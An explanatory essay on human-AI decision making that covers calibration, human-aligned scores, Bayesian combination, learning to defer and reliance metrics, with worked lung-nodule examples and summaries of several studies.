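A well-calibrated score can still mislead a person who knows things the model doesn't. Calibration compares scores with outcomes, but a doctor's confidence, for example, may differ between cases with the same score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that this can prevent someone who uses the scores sensibly from making the best decisions.

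They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the human and the AI each have some confidence in the same outcome. For a lung nodule, an AI confidence of 40% is an estimated 40% probability of cancer, so the nodule is more likely benign by that estimate. They assume that people follow a monotone policy, in which a rise in either confidence never makes them less likely to act. A doctor who calls a nodule malignant at an AI confidence of 40% would also do so at 60%, if nothing else changed.

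Suppose a model gives every nodule either a 40% or a 60% chance of being malignant, and a doctor is either confident or not confident that it is malignant. The four combinations are equally common. The table shows the share of nodules in each combination that are malignant.

| | Doctor confident | Doctor not confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence 40% | 70% | 10% |
| AI confidence 60% | 45% | 75% |

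The model is calibrated because the rates in the two rows average 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 57.5% of nodules are malignant when the doctor is confident and 42.5% when the doctor isn't.

The best policy calls a nodule malignant if the rate in its cell is above 50%. It is right in 70%, 90%, 55% and 75% of cases in the four cells, or 72.5% overall. But it isn't monotone, because a confident doctor must answer "malignant" when the AI's confidence is 40% and "benign" when it is 60%. The best monotone policy answers "benign" only if the AI's confidence is 40% and the doctor isn't confident, and it is right 70% of the time.

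The loss in this example is small. The monotone policy still beats both the model alone (60%) and the doctor alone (57.5%), so the team achieves complementarity without reaching the best policy.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations like this exist. In some of them, the model already outputs the true probability given everything in its input, so a better model with the same input wouldn't help. The proof doesn't show how common these situations are.

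### Human alignment

They propose a further requirement for scores, called human alignment. A model is perfectly aligned with a person if the probability of the outcome never falls as either one's confidence rises. For any two levels of human confidence h ≤ h′ and AI confidence b ≤ b′,

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′)

The table breaks this rule twice. When the doctor is confident, the rate falls from 70% to 45% as the AI's confidence rises. When the AI's confidence is 60%, the rate falls from 75% to 45% as the doctor becomes confident.

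Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always the best policy, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the best monotone policy without alignment. If the rates were 60% and 20% in the first row and 80% and 40% in the second, the model would be calibrated and aligned, and the best policy would be to follow the doctor. That policy would be right 70% of the time, the same as the best monotone policy in the original table.

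Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also bound the loss from imperfect alignment. Let α be the largest fall in the outcome rate as confidence rises (their definition also allows a small share of cases to be left out). If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best monotone policy loses at most 2.5 × α. This bound can be very loose. In the original table, α is 0.30, so the bound allows a loss of 75 percentage points, but the actual loss is 2.5 points.

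One way to achieve alignment is to multicalibrate the scores, treating each level of the human's confidence as a group. In the example, the system would change a score of 40% to 70% and a score of 60% to 45% for a confident doctor. For a doctor who isn't confident, it would change 40% to 10% and 60% to 75%. A doctor who answers "malignant" whenever the new score is above 50% follows the best policy and is right 72.5% of the time.

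This method requires the doctor to state a level of confidence before seeing the score, and the developers to have enough labelled cases to correct the scores separately at each level. Because the corrected score already accounts for the doctor's confidence, the benefit disappears if a confident doctor sees 45% and mentally raises it to 55%. The safest course is for the doctor to follow the score, which makes the arrangement much closer to combination than to assistance.

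Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in practice by analysing 15,063 answers from 471 people who had received AI advice. The four tasks were the same as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with distorted scores. The table shows the largest fall in the outcome rate as confidence rose, followed by three AUROCs.

| Task | Largest fall | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
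|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with AI did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. This result, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez count as support for their theory, is weak evidence because the advantage was only 0.003. On the income task, where alignment was worst, people with AI came within 0.001 of the AI alone, while on the paintings task they fell 0.047 short despite good alignment. Each task also had only about 32 questions, so one or two unusual pictures could make a model look misaligned.

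The data better support the assumption about behaviour. A higher AI score moved people's final confidence further upwards, whatever their initial confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that comparing different tasks can't show whether better alignment would improve decisions on any one of them.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tested this more directly in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). They asked four groups of about 100 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change both answers. They won a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost one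 for a wrong guess.

The researchers calibrated the AI by pairing each score with two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so the score was right on average. Three of the groups had this AI, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards were visible.

One group saw a random sample of the pile. Another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's score. The misaligned group saw a sample biased the other way. When the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied, each red card was a quarter as likely to be shown as a black one. When it had fewer, each red card was four times as likely to be shown. At a given AI score, participants in this group therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely.

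The fourth group saw the same kind of sample as the misaligned group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI scores using data from another 302 people. The table includes calibration errors from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's 2025 preprint.

| Visible cards | AI scores | Largest fall in outcome rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated difference | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
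| Misaligned | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misaligned | Multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups with the original scores, the misaligned group had the lowest ECE, so poor calibration can't explain its results.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess didn't match, the two better-aligned groups did at least 15 percentage points better than the misaligned group, but they did 1 to 2 points worse when it did.

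The 15-point gap probably overstates what better scores could achieve, because these three groups saw different cards but used the same AI. In the misaligned group, the cards and the AI often pointed to the same wrong colour, so the AI couldn't correct the mistake. Participants in this group also disagreed with the AI in fewer situations.

The comparison between the two misaligned groups is more useful to developers, who can change a model's scores but not what a doctor knows. Multicalibration improved final guesses by about 2 points whether or not the first guess had matched, but the evidence was strong for rounds where it had matched and weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from a finer correction or more data, because their correction used only five bins at each level of human confidence and removed less than half of the largest fall.

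The preprint also shows that the theorem explains little of the difference between the groups. The best monotone policy was only slightly less accurate in the misaligned group than in the others, while the accuracy of participants' final guesses differed more. Alignment therefore seems to have affected how well people used the AI more than the best accuracy they could have reached with it.

### Learning when to trust an aligned model

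Even if a good monotone policy exists, people still have to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much alignment could speed this up. It measures regret, the total benefit a learner loses over a series of decisions compared with following the best policy from the start.

Suppose a doctor has four levels of confidence and the AI can give 100 different scores. Without alignment, the doctor may have to learn the right decision for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a cutoff on the AI's score at each level of the doctor's confidence, so the doctor only has to learn four cutoffs.

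For H levels of human confidence, B different AI scores and T decisions, they prove that any learner's regret on the hardest problems is at least of order √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm has regret of at most order √(H × T × log T). Quadrupling the number of AI scores doubles the first bound but doesn't change the second.

The researchers then replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to several learning algorithms. Algorithms that look for cutoffs learned faster than one that treats every combination of human confidence and AI score separately, except on the income task. Alignment was imperfect, but a cutoff still works as long as the outcome rate rises with the AI's score at each level of human confidence, even if it doesn't also rise with the human's confidence.

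These learners were computer programs, so the results don't show that people would learn faster. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the true outcome after every decision, but a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Combining answers with Bayes' rule

Combination spares the doctor from working out how far to trust the score. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use Bayes' rule to merge the two answers. For each category, they calculate

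P(human's answer | category) × model's probability for the category

and divide by the total over all categories. The first term comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the human gives each answer when each category is the true one. The second is the model's probability after a correction such as temperature scaling.

Suppose a doctor correctly classifies 80% of malignant nodules and 80% of benign ones. The model gives a nodule an 80% probability of being malignant, and the doctor also answers "malignant". Multiplying the model's probability for each diagnosis by the doctor's chance of answering "malignant" under that diagnosis gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for malignant and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for benign. The combined probability of malignancy is 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 94%. If the doctor answers "benign" instead, both products are 0.16 and the combined probability is 50%.

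Combining human and classifier labels produced fewer errors than either alone on two sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10H, the human labels were wrong for 4.62% of pictures, one classifier's for 6.10% and the combined labels for 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H, whose pictures are blurred by noise, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. A weighted vote couldn't have achieved this, because with only two voters the one with more weight always wins. Kerrigan and colleagues also found that as few as ten labelled pictures were enough to estimate the combination rule's settings effectively.

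The rule assumes that the human's answer and the model's output are independent once we know the true category. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of all nodules an 80% probability of malignancy and the other half 20%. The doctor relies on exactly the same features and answers "malignant" for every nodule in the first half. This doctor is also right about 80% of malignant nodules and 80% of benign ones, so the confusion matrix is the same as before. The doctor's agreement adds no information, so only 80% of the nodules that both call malignant are malignant, but the rule still gives 94%.

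Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unlikely to hold exactly, but they found only relatively weak dependence in their two datasets. They also cite earlier work showing that such a rule can still choose the best category when the assumption is false. In the example, "malignant" is still the right choice. The error matters if the decision depends on how high the probability is, for instance if a surgeon operates only above 90%.

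### What combination does to calibration

Nalisnick and colleagues asked whether merged probabilities stay calibrated. Under the independence assumption, they stay calibrated within groups of cases separated by the model's scores, but not within groups the human can tell apart. A doctor may answer "malignant" whether 60% or 95% sure, and the merging rule uses only that answer from the doctor. The merged probability is then usually too high when the doctor is 60% sure and too low when the doctor is 95% sure.

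This problem isn't specific to Bayes' rule. In a simulation, Nalisnick and colleagues fitted the best possible merging rule directly to the outcomes. The rule's ECE was zero within the model's groups, but within the human's groups it was 0.090 when the human and the model had overlapping information and 0.144 when their information was independent. One remedy is to collect several human answers to each case, which would show how sure the human is. Another is to multicalibrate the model to the human's groups, much as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

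Bayes' rule also counts information twice when the human and the model both see it. Improving the model's calibration can then make the combined probability worse. In the example of the doctor who relies on the same features as the model, an uninformative model score of 50% would leave the combined probability at 80%, which is correct, while the calibrated score of 80% raises it to 94%.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with real human labels from ImageNet-16H. They used temperature scaling to vary how well calibrated a classifier was, then combined each version's predictions with the human labels. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination.

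If the doctor has different information, such as the patient's history, independence is more plausible but not guaranteed. Early cancers may cause few symptoms and also be faint on a scan, so the doctor and the model could both miss them. It is safer to measure how often nodules are malignant for each combination of doctor's answer and model score. This would reveal the 80% in the example, but it requires many cases that have both, along with a reliable label.

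### Why calibrated probabilities don't settle disagreements

These records are needed even if both the doctor and the model give calibrated probabilities, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. The following example with 100 nodules shows the problem.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Nodules | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50 | 50 |
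| 80% | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 25 | 10 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives 75 nodules an 80% chance of being malignant, and 60 of them are. The doctor gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them are malignant. The same counts hold for the model. Each alone classifies 75 of the 100 nodules correctly.

Two natural ways to merge their probabilities do worse than this. Averaging gives 60% whenever they disagree, so the answer is always "malignant", which is right for only 70 nodules. Following whichever probability is further from 50% also gives "malignant" every time.

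The best rule for these nodules is to answer "benign" whenever the doctor and the model disagree, which is right for 80. But this rule fails on a mirror-image set. In that set, both give 50 benign nodules a 20% chance of malignancy. For the other 50, of which 30 are malignant, one gives 20% and the other gives 60%. The rule then answers "benign" for every nodule and is right for 70, while the doctor and the model are each right for 75.

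Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worst agent, unless it essentially always follows the same agent. The only exception is when a calibrated agent gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because no further information could change it. Even 95% isn't enough, since a prediction of 95% may be right much less often when the other agent disagrees.

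Peng and colleagues suggest that one agent could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This is guaranteed to work only if the overriding agent is never wrong when certain, which is hard to verify. Otherwise, a rule for combining the two agents' decisions requires either that the agents be independent or that there be data on how they behave together.

Human alignment doesn't remove this need. The 100 nodules in the table are perfectly aligned, because the malignancy rate never falls as either probability rises. The best policy is therefore monotone, but the doctor still has to learn that a nodule is more likely malignant than benign only when both probabilities are 80%.

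The theorem shows that calibration can't guarantee success, even for people who reason about probabilities without error. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails.

### Deciding who should answer

Researchers call the rule that assigns cases in delegation a rejector. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that minimises errors. With x standing for everything the system can see about a case, the rejector should send the case to the human if

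P(human is right | x) ≥ highest P(category | x)

The system therefore needs data on how accurate the human is on each kind of case, not just overall. Suppose a model classifies 88% of lung nodules correctly, regardless of where they are in the lung. A doctor classifies 95% of those near the chest wall correctly and 75% of the rest, and the two kinds are equally common. The doctor's overall accuracy is 85%, so a system given only that figure would send every case to the model and be right 88% of the time. A system given both figures would send the nodules near the chest wall to the doctor and the rest to the model, and be right 91.5% of the time.

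One method is to train a classifier and a separate program that predicts the human's accuracy, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this can waste the classifier's limited capacity. If the human is already excellent on most cases, a simple classifier should concentrate on the others, even if this makes it less accurate overall.

They therefore train both parts together, with "defer" as an extra category. In each training case, the system is rewarded for giving a high probability to the true category, and also to "defer" if the human was right. Suppose that 80% of nodules of some kind are malignant, 20% are benign, and the human is right about 90% of them. The ideal outputs are these three figures divided by 1 + 0.9, which gives 42% for "malignant", 11% for "benign" and 47% for "defer". "Defer" has the highest output, so the case goes to the human. The probability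 of cancer is still 80%, so anyone who wants to display a confidence score has to convert the 42% first.

### When the human's knowledge is hidden

If the human and the model have the same information and the model gives the true probabilities, the human can't be more accurate and delegation has no benefit. For delegation to help, the human must have extra information, but that information isn't available to the rejector, which decides who handles each case. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group of similar-looking nodules. For half of these patients, the doctor knows a helpful medical history and is right 98% of the time. For the rest, the doctor is right only 50% of the time. The doctor's average accuracy is 74%, so the rejector sends every case to the model and accuracy is 80%. If the rejector could identify the patients with a helpful history, it could send them to the doctor and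 raise accuracy to 89%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector has to distinguish the cases where the human is better from those where the model is better. The more specialised the human's expertise is, the finer these distinctions become. A rejector that could make all of them might have enough information to replace the human. When the human has a lot of information the model lacks, Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination the more natural choice, because the human's answer carries some of that information into the result. But combination requires the human to answer every case, while delegation can leave most cases to the model.

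They also note that delegation preserves calibration in the sense that it doesn't change anyone's predictions. But the model's scores may no longer be calibrated on the cases it keeps. Suppose a model gives each of 100 nodules a score of 80%, and is right on 90% of the 50 near the chest wall and 70% of the other 50. If the rejector sends the first 50 to a doctor, the model is right on only 70% of the nodules it keeps, though their scores are still 80%. Researchers evaluating a delegation system should therefore check calibration again after the rejector has chosen the cases.

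### Simulated experts

To train and test a rejector, researchers need a person's answers to many labelled cases. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) found only two public datasets of real answers suitable for delegation among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other has 1,471 tweets, with an average of about 87 labels from each worker. Many researchers therefore simulate the experts, and how they do so can largely determine the results.

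One way to simulate an expert is to start with the true labels and add mistakes. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who is always right about some categories of picture and guesses on the others. This expert has information that the model lacks, because the simulation reads the answer from the true label. The mistakes depend only on the category, so the independence assumption behind Bayes' rule holds exactly. If a simulated doctor is right 80% of the time because a program flipped 20% of the true labels, and the doctor agrees with a calibrated score of 80%, the probability of cancer is 94%. Real doctors who look at the same scan as the model may be closer to the doctor whose agreement adds nothing.

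Another method trains a second classifier to simulate the expert, sometimes with extra information. Alves and colleagues warn that the two classifiers may agree too much, because they share most of their information and often use the same learning method. Such agreement would make the simulated expert look less useful than a real one might be.

Nalisnick and colleagues used this method with HAM10000, a collection of skin images. They used Bayes' rule to combine an image classifier with several simulated humans. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated human was a program that knew only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, but the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the simulated human was a copy of the image classifier. Both results fit the theory, but the researchers chose in advance how much information each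 pair shared, so the experiment can't show which simulated human is more like a dermatologist.

Alves and colleagues tried to make simulated experts more realistic by letting their error rates vary from case to case. They created 50 artificial fraud analysts who review applications for bank accounts. For each analyst,

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − α × s)

P(missed fraud) = σ(β₁ + α × s)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and s is a weighted sum of the application's features and an AI model's score. β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, and α sets how much those rates vary with s. If both β₀ and β₁ are −2 and α is 1, the chance of each error is 12% for an application with s = 0. With s = 1, the chance of a false alarm falls to 5%, but the chance of missing a fraud rises to 27%.

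These analysts differ from one another and can be biased, for example against older customers. But their error rates depend only on whether the application is fraudulent and on information the system also has. A rejector can therefore learn these rates from enough data, which makes the task easier than delegating to a doctor who knows a patient's history. The analysts' mistakes are also independent of each other once the features and the true label are known, so a forgery that doesn't show in the features won't fool all of them together.

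Real answers can have a similar problem if they come from many people. For each picture, Kerrigan and colleagues randomly chose one of the labels that different people had given. Their "human" therefore has the average habits of a crowd, and the results may not apply to a model paired with one particular doctor, who could tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

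## How team performance and reliance are scored

Suppose a doctor classifies 400 nodules as benign or malignant, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answers. The doctor's initial answers match the AI's on 300 nodules, and 240 of those answers are correct. On the other 100 nodules, the AI is correct on 56 and the doctor on 44. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctor keeps all 300 matching answers and gets 62 of the other 100 correct.

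Alone, the doctor gets 284 of the 400 nodules right (71%) and the AI gets 296 (74%). Together they get 302 right (75.5%), a gain of 4.5 percentage points over the doctor alone and 1.5 points over the AI, the better of the two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property, measured against the labels recorded in a dataset, and this team narrowly has it.

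### Beating the human and losing to the AI

The two gains can have opposite signs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over human | Gain over better of the two |
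|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews, but a website that wanted only accuracy should have let the AI decide alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the 14-point gain is the relevant measure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the team did so well on the birds.

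A meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to allow comparison across tasks. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. Teams outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when that was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

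Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The comparison was between experiments that showed confidence and experiments that didn't, so it doesn't test whether calibrated scores work better than miscalibrated ones.

*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update by the same three researchers, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of experiments. It covers only generative AI, so it adds little about the confidence scores of simple classifiers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

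The better-of-two baseline tends to be slightly too high when the human and the AI are about equally good, because whichever scored higher in the experiment probably did so partly by luck. This makes the team look slightly worse by comparison.

### Rates of reliance

The table sorts the 100 disagreements by who was right and whose answer the doctor finally gave, because accuracy doesn't measure how the doctor used the advice.

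| | Doctor switched to the AI's answer | Doctor kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (56) | 49 | 7 |
| Doctor was right (44) | 31 | 13 |

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 380 out of 400, or 95%. But as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't distinguish reliance from cases where the person already had the same answer. The switch fraction, which counts only the initial disagreements, is 80%. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved divided by the distance from their first answer to the AI's. A doctor who moves from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI's answer of 80% has a weight of 0.5.

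None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two that do:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that the person adopted after starting with a wrong answer. Here it is 49 out of 56, or 87.5%, so the under-reliance rate is 12.5%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person rejected after starting with the right answer. Here it is 13 out of 44, or 30%, so the over-reliance rate is 70%.

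*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the two relative measures, and another ten counted every final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance. The second method includes the 60 nodules that the doctor and the AI both got wrong from the start, so the over-reliance rate for the same doctor and decisions is 91 out of 104, or 87.5%.

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates can depend heavily on which questions are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had teams of experienced players in a trivia tournament answer questions, then see answers from two AI teammates and decide on a final answer. They report an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, or about 11 of the 666 questions that the players first answered correctly. On 604 of these, at least one AI gave the same answer as the players. On the other 62, the rate was 12.9%. The under-reliance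 rate was 3.9% overall, but 64.5% on the 31 questions where one AI repeated the players' mistake and the other was right.

Despite such errors, these teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate.

### The rational benchmark

Even an ideal decision-maker would have over-reliance and under-reliance rates above zero. Suppose the 100 disagreements include 60 solid nodules and 40 faint ones, and nothing else the doctor can see helps separate good advice from bad.

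| | Solid | Faint | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI right | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Doctor right at first | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Doctor switched to the AI's answer | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Final answer right | 45 | 17 | 62 |

The best policy is to follow the AI on solid nodules and ignore it on faint ones, which gives 80 right answers. But a doctor who follows this policy accepts wrong advice on 12 of the 44 nodules where the doctor was right, an over-reliance rate of 27%, and rejects correct advice on 8 of the 56 where the AI was right, an under-reliance rate of 14%. Nobody with the same information could avoid these errors without making more errors on other nodules.

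*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information.

1. The baseline is the score from always following the same source. Always following the AI gives 56 right answers and always following the doctor gives 44, so the baseline is 56.
2. The rational benchmark is the score from the best policy, 80. The most that teamwork can add is therefore 24.
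3. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The best level is 60% and the doctor's is 80%, so the doctor over-relies.
4. The next step is to find the best score possible at the doctor's own reliance level. Someone who must follow the AI 80 times should choose all 60 solid nodules and 20 faint ones, which gives 48 + 4 + 16 = 68 right answers.
5. The loss from relying the wrong amount is 80 − 68 = 12. The loss from failing to tell good advice from bad is 68 − 62 = 6. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide both by the possible gain of 24, which gives 0.50 and 0.25. The doctor achieved the remaining quarter of the possible gain.

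A general warning to be more sceptical could reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second, the doctor has to learn that the AI is unreliable on faint nodules.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, also about fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from teamwork, and the experiment couldn't have shown much complementarity. In another, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

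The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. No two questions in that experiment had the same text, so the main calculation assumed that the rational decision-maker could learn the right answer to each one from the data. In the nodule example, this would raise the benchmark from 80 to 100 and make the doctor look much worse. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they report the same conclusions.

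The benchmark also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, but people sometimes find a third answer. In the trivia tournament, teams were right in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AIs had started with the right answer.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports similar results from a larger reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' data. People achieved only 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always picked the right source, and on every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse with it than without it. Riedl and Weidmann also asked whether the team's advantage over both the human and the AI would hold for new questions of the same kind. It did for two tasks about judging the sentiment of texts, but not for the law school questions.

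Results differed among 667 people who could converse with a language model. Their accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with a much weaker model, and they improved even on questions the model couldn't answer alone. Measures based on accepting or rejecting one piece of advice would miss much of this benefit.

### When a wrong answer is a mistake

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should judge decisions by the information available at the time. For example, if a forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, taking an umbrella is a good decision even if the day turns out dry. They also argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, how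 the researchers will score their answers, and enough about how the AI's output relates to the truth.

Their example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight, the AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a confidence score. They lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed. The researchers find that explanations make participants follow wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

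This conclusion doesn't follow, because the score may not give participants the probability of a delay. Suppose the AI gives 100 flights a score of 80% and is right about 80 of them. It could be right about 69 of the 75 that it predicts will be on time (92%) but only 11 of the 25 that it predicts will be delayed (44%). Participants who see "delayed, 80%" should then book the flight, but they have no way to know this. Hullman and colleagues recommend using a score that is the probability that the particular prediction is right.

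One review examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the tasks had a true answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support such conclusions. A common fault was to tell participants how accurate the model was on its usual test data, then show them cases on which its accuracy was different.

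People already know things about flights or nodules, but Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment that relies on this knowledge, instead of giving participants all the information, also tests whether their beliefs match the researchers' dataset. It is better to record participants' own answers first and treat them as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do.

The argument limits what researchers can conclude about people, but they can still measure the AI's effect. If a randomised experiment finds higher accuracy with the AI than without it, the AI caused the improvement, even if participants lacked the information to do their best. But if participants follow a badly calibrated score and do worse, the score may be at fault.

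### Overlapping errors

How much a team can gain depends on whether the human and the AI make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They used the most common answer among three people as the human answer and compared it with the answer from Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

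| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because choosing the human answer there would correct the AI, and the 15.5% the risk, because doing so there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew which source to choose would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet and 62.5% for the humans. That person's gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

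They measure the overlap between errors by the covariance, which they call excess joint error:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong)

For these questions it is 0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347, or 0.090. The opportunity then follows from the accuracies and the overlap:

opportunity = P(human right) × P(AI wrong) − excess joint error

The opportunity is 0.217 − 0.090 = 0.127, or 12.7%. If the errors had been independent, it would have been 21.7%, even though neither the humans nor Sonnet would have been more accurate.

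Assistance can increase this overlap while barely changing average accuracy. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Their accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 62.5% unassisted. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong alone, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% unassisted, which reduces the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy was 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong alone, it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% unassisted. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies without documented random assignment, so differences between participants may explain part of these results.

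They also tested rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate, so most of the possible gain from choosing between them was not achieved.

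### Random label errors

All these measures depend on the labels being correct. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, which still allows up to one wrong label in ten.

Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-category task is wrong, and the errors are random. A right answer matches the label with probability 1 − e. A wrong answer matches it with probability e, because there are only two categories. If people's true accuracy is q, their measured accuracy is

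q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × q

The e at the start is the same with and without the AI, so it cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other. A true gain of D therefore appears as

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × D

If one label in ten is wrong at random (e = 0.1), a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% appears as a rise from 66% to 74%, or 8 points instead of 10. An experiment then needs about 1.6 times as many cases to detect the same true gain. Random label errors shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

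Random label errors also create apparent reliance errors. If the doctor had made the right choice in all 100 disagreements, label errors in 10% of cases would still produce a measured over-reliance rate of about 12% and an under-reliance rate of 8%.

Wrong labels also make the overlap between human and AI errors look larger than it is, because when both answer a mislabelled case correctly, both are counted as wrong. For the 400 nodules, this would raise the excess joint error from 0.075 to 0.093.

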